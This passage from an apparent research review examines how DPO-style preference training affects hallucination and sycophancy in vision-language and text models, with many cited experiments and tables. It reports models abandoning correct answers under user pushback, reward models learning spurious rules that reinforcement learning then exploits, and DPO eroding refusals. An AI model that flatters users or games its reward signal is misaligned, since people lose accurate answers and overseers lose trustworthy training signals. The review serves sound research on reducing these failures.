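Sun, Li and colleagues then left the 20 heads switched on but reduced their attention to text and increased it to the image. CHAIR$_S$, the percentage of captions with an invented object, fell from 51.8 to 32.1. A further adjustment, which spreads attention more evenly over the tokens, lowered it to 28.8. The model's MM-Vet score rose from 27.6 to 32.0, so it hadn't become less capable.

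HaloProbe's result is compatible with this, since 20 heads out of 1,024 have little influence on an average. However, the formula Sun, Li and colleagues used to pick the heads doesn't hold position fixed. Invented objects come late, when the model has more of its own text to attend to, so some of the 20 heads may matter more for late words of any kind. The fall in CHAIR$_S$ is stronger evidence, because it came from changing what the heads do. Language habits seem to cause many invented objects, at least in this model.

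### The habit of saying "yes"

Vision-language models also tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, and this error seems to have a different cause. On HallusionBench, a test with optical illusions and other difficult pictures, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" to 89.8% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for only 42.2%.

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, traced much of this bias to the system prompt, the fixed text that comes before the image and the question. The system prompt receives a lot of attention, though it contains almost nothing relevant to the answer. They moved all the attention from one part of the input to another in the last eight of the model's 32 layers.

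| Attention moved | Accuracy | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 89.8% |
| From the question to the image | 47.2% | 83.4% |
| From the system prompt to the image | 51.5% | 65.8% |
| From the system prompt to the question | 58.0% | 39.1% |

Extra attention to the question helped more than extra attention to the image, which suggests that neglect of the image was not the main cause of the errors. Removing attention to the system prompt without redirecting it changed almost nothing, so the improvement apparently depended on moving that attention to the rest of the input.

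This explanation may not apply far beyond one family of older models. Sharing the freed attention between the image and the question gave inconsistent results on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, and it never improved accuracy by more than 0.5% on Qwen2-VL-7B. Even on LLaVA-1.5-7B, it lowered accuracy from 79.0% to 72.8% on MME, a test that often asks about famous landmarks and films. It also made little difference on questions with the options A and B, so the finding does little to explain why models invent objects in descriptions.

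### Which errors would hiding the image miss?

Some invented objects come from the picture itself. In an example from *EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model describes apples and oranges at a fruit stand that has bananas and kiwis but neither of those fruits. The researchers found the three image vectors that the words "apples" and "oranges" attended to most. When they set those vectors to zero, the apples and oranges disappeared from the description and the kiwis appeared. The nearest words to those vectors in the model's vocabulary were "apple" and "orange", so the mistake was already present in the model's representation of the picture.

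Che and colleagues repeated this on 200 photographs that reliably caused hallucinations. Zeroing the five most-attended vectors removed 74% of the invented objects. Zeroing eight removed about 80% of them, but only about 10% of the real objects.

Hiding the image is supposed to make the model invent details, but here hiding a small part of it removed the inventions. Both results can be right. In another of the paper's examples, the model attends to a baseball that is in the image while inventing a baseball glove. The link between balls and gloves could well be a language habit, but the ball has to be visible for the habit to have any effect. Hiding the ball therefore removes the cue for inventing a glove along with the visual evidence.

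Other errors begin even earlier, in the vision encoder. When Kim, Yoon and Kong (2026), in *Focus Matters*, changed the values of certain weakly attended tokens there, the model became less likely to name objects that weren't in the image, while the probability of naming real ones changed much less. Blocking the language model's attention to the encoder's output, as Amirloo and colleagues do, would not reproduce these errors, because it hides the faulty encoding from the language model.

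Errors can also build on one another. Sun, Li and colleagues describe a caption in which the model wrongly mentioned a handbag and people, which led it to add a conversation. Repeatedly restoring the correct text, after each token in POVID or each sentence in BDHS, stops most of these chains of errors early.

The following table sets out which natural errors hiding the image should provoke. These are predictions from the mechanisms above, not measurements.

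| Natural error | Would hiding the image provoke it? |
|---|---|
| An object typical of the scene, such as a sink in a bathroom | Yes, especially if the rest of the scene stays visible |
| An object suggested by another, such as a glove by a ball | Yes, if the ball stays visible or the text mentions it |
| A misread object, such as one fruit taken for another | Rarely, because the misleading detail is hidden too |
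| A wrong "yes" | Perhaps, but for a different reason |
| An error that follows from an earlier one | Rarely, if the method keeps restoring the correct text |

HII-DPO's masks suit the first two rows well, because they hide one kind of object and leave its surroundings visible. Noise over the whole picture is harder to match to a row. It may blur a kiwi enough that the model mistakes it for an apple, so it could cause some misreadings that hiding the object completely would not.

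An elicited error with the wrong cause can still be useful. When DPO scores a rejected response with the clear picture in the prompt, it lowers that response's probability regardless of why the model first wrote it. If a model says "yes" because the image is hidden, and would also wrongly say "yes" with the image in view, the pair trains against a real mistake. The cause still matters because it determines which errors are collected. None of these studies shows how common each row of the table is in ordinary use, and Che and colleagues' 74% comes from photographs selected because they cause trouble.

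### Would the unaltered model make the error?

The importance of probability under normal conditions is the subject of OPA-DPO, the method that Yang, Luo and colleagues developed. Their argument starts from the fact that DPO, in theory, balances a reward for preferred answers against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

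The divergence would be infinite if the starting probability were zero, but the penalty for a tiny starting probability is small. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in ten adds only about 1.8 to the divergence, or 0.18 after multiplying by a $\beta$ of 0.1. The shrinking weight on each pair is the more serious obstacle.

This argument is about chosen responses. Their separate objection to rejected responses is that errors written in by another model are not the model's own.

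OPA-DPO deals with both problems. The model first answers questions about 4,800 pictures. GPT-4V marks the hallucinations sentence by sentence and corrects them with as few changes as possible. Fine-tuning on the corrected answers and the dataset's reference answers makes such answers more probable. DPO starts from this fine-tuned model and uses the corrected and reference answers as the chosen responses. The rejected responses are the model's original answers, so their errors are natural rather than elicited.

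The loss also has a term that contrasts the full picture with one with 30% of its pixels masked, and another that stops the chosen responses from becoming less likely. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are below, in percent. Lower is better in the first two columns, and coverage is the share of real objects that the descriptions mention.

| Training | AMBER responses with a hallucination | Object HalBench responses with an invented object | AMBER coverage |
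|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 51.6 |
| POVID | 34.3 | 50.7 | 51.3 |
| OPA-DPO, fine-tuning step only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 52.8 |
| OPA-DPO, DPO step only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 48.0 |
| OPA-DPO, both steps | 11.6 | 13.0 | 47.9 |

Adding the fine-tuning step roughly halved the errors that remained after DPO alone, but made descriptions slightly less complete. Yang and colleagues also found that, for 200 answers GPT-4V had changed substantially, DPO alone barely raised the average log-probability per token, while the two steps together clearly raised it.

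These results are limited evidence about elicited negatives, because the rejected responses were the same natural errors with and without the fine-tuning step. Fine-tuning changed how likely the model was to produce the chosen responses. The experiment therefore supports the claim that improbable chosen responses make DPO less effective, but it doesn't test whether improbable rejected responses do too.

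Other comparisons also suggest that natural errors are not enough by themselves. Nam and Jeong report that, on Object HalBench, 39.0% of responses contained invented objects after training with HA-DPO, which rejects the model's own answers in favour of corrected versions. The rate for POVID was lower, at 31.6%. SENTINEL, which takes both responses from the model, had a rate of 5.3%. But TPR, which Nam and Jeong class among the methods that alter responses, had a rate of 11.0%, so altered responses can work fairly well.

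POVID cut the rate by about 20 points in Nam and Jeong's table but by only 5 in Yang and colleagues' tests. With that much variation between papers, small differences between methods mean little.

More direct evidence on rejected responses comes from text models. *SeaPO* (2025) prompts models to insert errors of different severity into answers and uses the results as rejected responses. Errors labelled "major" worked best, while "critical" ones brought almost no improvement. The paper concludes that negatives must be of reasonable quality. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) similarly argues that damaged pictures used as negatives become too easy to tell apart when the damage is drastic. Severe errors aren't necessarily improbable, but a model is presumably less likely to make an outrageous mistake than a moderate one.

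### Real conditions and artificial ones

Much of this uncertainty doesn't apply to sycophantic errors. When a user writes "I like answer A" and the model wrongly agrees, the unaltered model has made the error in reply to the same prompt that appears in the loss, so the error is one it has a real probability of making there. Users also volunteer wrong opinions in ordinary use. The mix of errors can still be too narrow, as Gupta and colleagues found when they moved the user's opinion to the end of the prompt.

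Instructing a model to flatter is more artificial. Ling and colleagues remove the instruction from the prompt afterwards, but a model that opens with "You are absolutely right!" on request may seldom do so otherwise, so their negatives need the same check as any others.

Users almost never send pictures with diffusion noise, and no deployed model runs with its retrieval heads switched off. These artificial conditions can still produce realistic errors, such as "fork" after "knife", but researchers have to measure whether they do. Interfering with a model's attention can also produce text unlike anything it normally writes. Zohrabi and colleagues tested a change to LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention that was meant to reduce hallucination. The longest repeated stretch in a description grew from an average of 3.2 tokens to 7.0, and one description of a pan of food kept repeating "rice pilaf". This change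 differed from those used to elicit errors, but it shows that altering attention can make a model's writing less fluent.

HII-DPO keeps the damaged picture in the training prompt. Users don't send such prompts, so the error's probability with the undamaged picture is still what matters for ordinary use.

Elicited and natural errors would be fairly easy to compare in image descriptions. CHAIR can already identify invented objects in ordinary captions of photographs whose objects are labelled, and a researcher could sort these alongside the elicited ones. A detector such as HaloProbe could extend the search to unlabelled photographs, but its errors are not evenly spread. Its average accuracy was only 62.3% in a test restricted to invented objects named unusually early and real objects named unusually late. A sample collected with it would probably contain too many invented objects named late,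 so the natural errors would need some checking before they could serve as the standard.

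## Does training remove the error, or teach the model to spot tampered text?

Even if elicited errors matched natural ones exactly, training on them might not remove the error. For example, a model's answers to noisy pictures might contain both invented forks and garbled phrases. The model could then lower the DPO loss by learning to avoid only the garbled phrases, and it would still invent forks.

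### Everything that separates the two sources

Suppose one source, C, writes every chosen response and another, R, writes every rejected one. Given the two responses $a$ and $b$ in random order, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $a$ is the one from C:

$$P(a \text{ from } C) = \frac{p_C(a)\,p_R(b)}{p_C(a)\,p_R(b) + p_R(a)\,p_C(b)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)} - \log\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

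DPO fits an expression of the same form, $\sigma(r(a) - r(b))$, where the implicit reward $r(y)$ is $\beta$ times the change in the log-probability of $y$ since training began. The loss is therefore lowest when $r(y)$ equals $\log p_C(y)/p_R(y)$ plus a constant. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues) uses this result to predict which traits a model will pick up from its training pairs.

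As in Pan and colleagues' formula, a feature's effect on the reward depends only on how common it is among chosen and rejected responses, whether the feature is an error, a certain length or a tone. Say that 10% of chosen responses and 80% of rejected ones contain an invented object, while 1% of chosen responses and 30% of rejected ones contain a garbled phrase. An invented object then changes a response's reward by log(0.10/0.80), or −2.1, and a garbled phrase changes it by log(0.01/0.30), or −3.4. The garbled phrase lowers the reward more than the error does, although most rejected responses don't have one.

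*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the reward is a weighted sum of features. A surface feature can gain weight because it is more common on one side of the training pairs, or because it tends to accompany the feature that matters, as length would if longer answers contained more invented objects. Both effects come from the way the researcher produced the pairs, so producing more pairs the same way doesn't help.

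Liang and colleagues measured hedging, one surface trait that spread like this. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with DPO on pairs they labelled using a judge model's ratings. Across three hallucination benchmarks, the trained model used "appears to be" and its variants about twice as often as before, and "seems to be" about four times as often. Some of the extra hedging may be justified caution, but judge models also give answers higher scores when hedges are added without changing the claims.

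### A reward model that learned the wrong rule

Researchers can easily measure this problem in a reward model by testing it on pairs from a different source. Amirloo and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets and recorded how often each one scored the chosen response above the rejected one in pairs it hadn't seen. They also asked LLaVA-1.6-7B, which had no reward training, which response was better. Random guessing would score 0.5.

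| Reward training | Starting model | Score on RLHF-V | Score on POVID | Score on VLFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POVID pairs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| RLHF-V pairs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| VLFeedback pairs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| POVID pairs | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| POVID and RLHF-V pairs | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| None, asked to judge | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.79 |

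A reward model that had learned nothing useful for RLHF-V would score about 0.5 on it. The POVID-trained model scored 0.24, preferring the wrong response about three times out of four, so it must have learned a rule that works backwards on RLHF-V.

Amirloo and colleagues suspect that the rule depends on whether the chosen or the rejected response was edited. In POVID, GPT-4V edited a correct answer to make the rejected response, while in RLHF-V, people edited a faulty answer to make the chosen one. A reward model that learns to prefer unedited text will therefore do very well on POVID and badly on RLHF-V, and one that learns to prefer edited text will do the opposite. They didn't test this directly, and the two datasets differ in other ways, but the explanation fits the numbers well.

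The last row makes the result look worse, because LLaVA-1.6-7B could already pick the better RLHF-V response 82% of the time when asked, but only 34% of the time after reward training on POVID. The two figures measure preference in different ways, so the drop is only approximate. Mixing the datasets meant that, on average, an edit no longer indicated which response was better, and it raised the RLHF-V score to 0.68. However, a model can still learn a separate clue for each dataset, and the mixed model scored only 0.63 on VLFeedback.

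They next tried reinforcement learning with PPO and RLOO. Responses collapsed when the reward model was trained on POVID. With a reward model trained on VLFeedback, training was stable but didn't reliably beat plain DPO. VLFeedback's larger size may have helped, and its pairs also consist of answers that models wrote normally and GPT-4V then ranked.

DPO on the full set of POVID pairs worked reasonably well, raising POPE from 86.4 to 88.1 and MMHal-V from 2.75 to 3.07. DPO probably handles these pairs better than reinforcement learning because it trains on a fixed set, and the weight on each pair shrinks as the model learns it. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new text and moves towards whatever scores highest, so it finds and exploits a bad rule in the reward model. Pairs with a strong artefact are therefore riskier for a reward model than for DPO. Nvidia trained its reward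 model on provoked refusals and jailbroken answers, but mixed them with human preference data, which should make such a rule less useful.

This test is only indirect evidence about self-elicited errors, because GPT-4V wrote the errors in these POVID pairs, and a model's own errors don't have another model's style. But a reward model could still learn to recognise the writer in both BDHS and POVID's noise stage, because the chosen response comes from a dataset and the model writes at least part of the rejected one. Amirloo and colleagues didn't train a reward model on BDHS pairs, which would have shown how easily it could learn this.

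### Sycophancy from pairs that contain none

Models can also pick up a source's traits when no single response displays them. Blank and colleagues studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly, then pushed back with one of 11 messages, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

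The DPO data contained no obvious cause. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 examples were conversations with more than one turn. A search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none of those showed sycophancy. A judge model classified 5.9% of the chosen responses as agreeing with the user, compared with 6.4% of the rejected ones.

The cause seems to be who wrote the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. Under the same pushback, the larger model abandoned correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. After DPO on these pairs alone, OLMo's rate of abandoning correct answers was 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%.

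They repeated the training with 15 pairs of source models. The log ratio of the two sources' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Six other preference losses produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone produced less than half of DPO's increase in sycophancy, so most of the effect depends on the contrast with the rejected responses.

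A data-attribution method picked out the 60,000 pairs most closely linked to the change in behaviour, but filtering them out made little difference. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs chosen by the same method had cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

A simpler explanation may be that DPO taught OLMo to follow instructions more readily. Several of the 11 messages tell the model to correct itself, so this test counts following them as sycophancy. Larger models are also usually better at doing what the latest message asks. Even so, OLMo learned an unwanted behaviour that nobody could have found by reading the pairs.

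This is a reason to take elicited negatives and the correct answers paired with them from the same model. RHIO took its faithful answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and its unfaithful ones from a damaged Llama-2 model. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so training on such pairs might make a model more faithful to documents but also more inclined to give in to users. The risk is somewhat lower for most collections of elicited negatives because they are much smaller than the 75,000 or more pairs OLMo needed to reach the full effect.

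The same result also helps explain why elicitation can work. If one model writes both responses and only the eliciting condition differs, traits that the condition doesn't affect cancel out of the ratio. Let $x$ be the normal prompt and $\tilde{x}$ the prompt under the eliciting condition. Pan and colleagues' formula for the end point of DPO training then becomes

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid \tilde{x})}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

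This is context-aware decoding applied to whole responses, with $1/\beta$ as the strength of the subtraction. In theory, DPO on such pairs builds the subtraction into the model, so it no longer needs two sets of predictions for every token. RetMask comes close to this ideal because the same model writes both answers and the only difference is whether its retrieval heads are on. But the ratio also includes any side effects of the condition, such as complaints about blur or less fluent sentences.

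### What changes inside the model

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared training on real preference pairs with training on shuffled ones. In each prompt, a user proposes an answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" The user is wrong in half of the 1,000 training pairs, and the chosen response corrects them. In the other half the user is right and the chosen response agrees, so a model can't do well by always disagreeing.

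The control used the same prompts and responses from the same pool, but the chosen response in each pair was selected at random. It gave the model the same amount of training but nothing consistent to learn.

DPO on the real pairs lowered sycophancy from 28% to 2% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% on Gemma-2-2B-IT. To find out whether the training had changed how the models represent mistakes, Pandey trained a simple classifier on their activations to detect when the user was wrong, then tested whether it could separate true statements from false ones with no user opinion involved. The table gives its AUROC.

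| Model | Before training | Real pairs | Shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

All the changes are smaller than the 0.05 limit Pandey set in advance. Mistral's internal signal that a statement was false apparently stayed much the same after training, but the model became far less likely to agree with false statements. The result for Gemma is weaker, because its signal started only 0.174 above chance and lost about a seventh of that.

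An unchanged signal is not a problem for sycophancy, where the error was failing to use information the model already had. But it doesn't show whether training removed the tendency to agree or only suppressed it. Another of Pandey's experiments suggests suppression. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B gave in to wrong users 39% of the time, and its successor, Llama-3.3-70B, only 3.5%. When Pandey removed the part of the activations that tracks whether the user is wrong, the older model's rate rose by 10.5 percentage points and the newer one's by 27. However, Meta updated the model's post-training between the two versions, so this is weak evidence about DPO in particular.

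Pandey also compared a Mistral model with Zephyr-7B, a version trained further with ordinary DPO, and found that sycophancy had grown 3.6-fold. That agrees with Blank and colleagues' finding that general preference data can make a model more sycophantic.

The held-out questions in Pandey's DPO experiment had the same wording as the training prompts, so we can't tell from the 2% whether Mistral would resist other kinds of pressure. We also can't tell from the unchanged classifier scores whether it learned to judge the user's claim or to react to the phrase "Am I correct?"

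### When the right answer becomes less likely too

Making the two responses nearly identical is one way to avoid surface artefacts, but it can cause likelihood displacement, in which training also lowers the probability of the chosen response. This happened in SCOPE when it mixed in too few tokens from the pre-trained model. DPO allows it because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. If the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 5 and that of the rejected one falls by 15, the loss improves as much as if the chosen one had risen by 10 and the rejected one had not changed.

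When training lowers the probability of one response, the probability of others must rise. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

An example with invented numbers shows how. A language model scores each word by multiplying a vector that represents the text so far by a vector for the word. In this example, both vectors are single numbers, and the words have the values −4 for "Never", −3 for "No" and 3 for "Yes". To raise "No" relative to "Never", training has to increase the number for the text. An increase of 0.1 changes the score of "Never" by −0.4, of "No" by −0.3 and of "Yes" by +0.3. "No" gains 0.1 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains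 0.6 on "No".

The same thing happened with refusals. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request in a set, and both were refusals in over 70% of cases. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the same requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. On Gemma-2B-IT, it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Irpan and colleagues' result on Gemini 2.5 Flash may have a similar cause, since many of their "rejected" responses were probably correct answers worded differently.

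To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the model's hidden vectors:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

$H^+$ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen response, and $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. When a dataset was divided into groups by score and the model was trained on each group separately, the chosen responses lost more probability in the higher-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts how many tokens differ, was not a useful predictor. Training only on the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals and worked better than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss.

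Displacement may come from earlier fine-tuning as well as from similarity. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that if a model has already learned the chosen responses through fine-tuning, their average implicit reward is $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which can't be positive, so any change to the model makes these responses less likely on average. This can't be the whole cause, because Razin and colleagues also saw displacement in models without that fine-tuning. It may still affect BDHS, whose chosen responses come from LLaVA's own training data. SCOPE avoids it by fine-tuning on one half of the data and taking its pairs from the other.

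*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the fall to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply. *SLIME* (2026) notes that rejected responses are often fluent and partly right, so sharply lowering their probability can also make good text less likely. Its loss keeps the chosen response likely and penalises extremely low probabilities for the rejected response's tokens. This suits elicited negatives, which may be correct descriptions except for a single wrong word.

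A fall in the likelihood of the chosen responses during DPO training is not always serious. In a vision-language experiment in *ACPO* (2026), the implicit reward of these responses rose early in training and then fell to about 2, while that of the rejected ones fell to −25. The paper calls this likelihood displacement, but a reward of 2 is still positive, so the chosen responses remained more likely than before training. A fall is more dangerous in tasks such as mathematics, where few answers are right and the lost probability will probably go to a wrong one.

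### Training that works without the picture

A vision-language model can also lower the loss by ignoring the image. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 ranked pairs, then repeated the training with every image removed. The model trained without images scored about the same or slightly better on MMHal-Bench. DPO had evidently taught the model which text people or judges prefer, regardless of what the image shows.

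DPO with images raised the score only from 2.11 to 2.28, on a test of 96 questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training without images can greatly reduce hallucination. But it does show that a model can improve slightly on a hallucination test without this proving that it has learned to use the image.

Their remedy, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. One compares pictures instead of answers, like the mask loss in TL-DPO. It makes the chosen response more likely with the full picture than with a random crop of less than 20% of it. The other term is an anchor against displacement:

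$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid v, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid v, x)} - \delta\right)$$

Here $v$ is the picture, $x$ is the question and $\delta$ is zero by default. This term contains no rejected response, so the model can reduce it only by making the chosen response more likely.

| Training of Bunny-v1.0-3B | MMHal-Bench (higher is better) | CHAIR$_S$ (lower is better) |
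|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 |
| DPO with the anchor | 2.36 | 40.3 |
| DPO with the picture comparison | 2.50 | 34.3 |
| mDPO (both) | 2.96 | 27.0 |

The picture comparison helped more than the anchor, and the two together worked best. Scores improved most on questions with a false premise about the image, from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17 with mDPO. Part of the fall in CHAIR$_S$ may come from shorter descriptions, since the share of real objects that Bunny mentioned in another test fell from 75.6% to 67.4%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO lowered CHAIR$_S$ from 54.7 to 35.7 without reducing that share.

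The choice of the worse picture also mattered. Bunny's CHAIR$_S$ was 40.7 when an unrelated picture replaced the crop, presumably because the mismatch is so easy to detect that the model learns little from it.

A model can also learn a text-only shortcut from elicited negatives. They contain what a model says when it lacks the evidence, so the rejected response is often the more predictable of the two. A model could favour the chosen responses just by avoiding the expected word. It would stop inventing forks beside knives, but it would also overlook real forks. Shin's model, trained on errors produced without the picture, did start to deny objects that were there. But its answers also came to depend much more on the picture, so this shortcut can't fully explain its behaviour.

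Removing the images, as Wang and colleagues did, would be an easy check for BDHS or POVID. If training without images lowered hallucination just as much, most of the benefit would have to come from the text.

### Building pairs with fewer artefacts

Small differences help, but a small edit can still be easy to recognise. Lai and colleagues got better results when GPT-4.1 changed as few words as possible. GPT-4V also made its POVID errors by editing correct answers, but reward models still learned a rule from them that failed on other data.

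Razin and colleagues' work adds that the two responses should differ clearly in meaning. Changing "plate" to "fork" makes a sentence false by altering one word. Rewriting "a clock tower" as "a tower with a clock" alters more words but keeps the meaning, so a model trained to reject the second phrase learns nothing about the picture. BDHS's similarity filter removes some of these rephrasings. The CHES score might remove them more reliably because it uses the model's own representations, but Razin and colleagues tested it only on text models.

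Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, put the two aims into one measure, which divides the wanted difference by the total difference:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

$r_\Delta$ is how much higher a reward model scores the chosen response than the rejected one, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance between them, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference in their log-probabilities under the starting model. Across the models trained in the paper, this measure had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval. For elicited negatives, the measure's weak point is the reward model, which could give an artefact a high score.

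Taking both responses in a pair from one source removes more of the differences between them than editing can. Huang and Goyal trained Llama-3.2-1B on four kinds of pairs and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, adjusting for length.

| Training pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.2% |
| Both responses from Llama-3.2-1B, ranked by a reward model | 22.8% |
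| Both from Gemma-2-9B, ranked by a reward model | 24.6% |
| One from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B, ranked by a reward model | 20.0% |
| The same mixed pairs, with Gemma's response always chosen | 10.3% |

The last two rows use the same text. The reward model had preferred Gemma's response about 70% of the time, so always choosing Gemma's reversed roughly 30% of the labels, which left the model worse than before training. Some of the damage must come from the wrong labels, but the model also picked up Gemma's style, such as its frequent emojis.

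Elicited pairs also have fixed labels, because the response written under the eliciting condition is always the rejected one. A shared source is therefore especially important for them. Blank and colleagues likewise advise choosing source models with similar levels of sycophancy, for example by having a judge select from a large pool of models.

A researcher who already suspects a particular artefact can add ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ only in surface features. Moya and colleagues pick one of the two at random and label it as preferred. If the model has learned to dislike garbled phrases, a tie could pair a correct description with a garbled version that makes the same claims. The random label gives the model no reason to prefer either version, so training weakens the dislike. Ties have no effect when the model is already indifferent between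 the two responses, so Moya and colleagues select the ones where its preference is strongest. This achieved similar results to random selection with fewer ties. The method can't correct for artefacts that nobody has thought of.

For pictures, a stronger precaution is to use each response as both a chosen and a rejected example. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* describes earlier methods, including SymMPO, that match each response with a picture that contradicts it. "A knife and a plate" would be the chosen response for one photograph and the rejected response for another that shows a knife and a fork. If every response is chosen and rejected equally often, the model can't tell from the wording alone which it is, so it has to use the picture. Pandey's balanced questions do the same for agreement, and Nvidia's pairs do it for refusals.

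### Controls that separate the error from its traces

A control with shuffled labels shows that an effect depends on the labels and not just on further training. It can't show whether the model learned from the error or from an artefact, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and both. To tell them apart, a researcher would need rejected responses that have one without the other.

| Rejected responses | Contain the error? | Contain traces of the eliciting condition? |
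|---|---|---|
| Elicited negatives | Yes | Yes |
| Responses written under the same condition that happen to be correct | No | Yes |
| The same kind of error from ordinary output | Yes | No |

If the correct responses in the second row work nearly as well as the elicited negatives, training is mostly acting on the traces. These responses are easy to collect because they are the ones methods such as BDHS try to filter out. Ma and Okazaki ran a rough version of this test by disabling randomly chosen heads instead of retrieval heads. On Llama-3.1, this reproduced part of RetMask's gain.

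Another test requires no retraining and changes only the text that the trained model scores. Feng and colleagues exposed the shortcut in guard models by adding a refusal sentence to harmful text. One could similarly insert a garbled phrase into a true description, or repair the wording of a false one, and measure how much each change affects the response's log-probability compared with the untrained model. A large drop for the garbled but true description would suggest that the model had learned to spot tampered text.

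The most direct test uses errors collected in a different way, as in Amirloo and colleagues' reward-model experiment. After DPO, a model's implicit reward can rank pairs just as a reward model does, so researchers could train on masked pictures and test on human-corrected captions. A score well above 0.5 would mean the training had taught the model something about truth that carries over. A score near 0.5 would be harder to interpret, because the second set might contain other kinds of error. A score well below 0.5 would suggest the model had learned to recognise the tampering.
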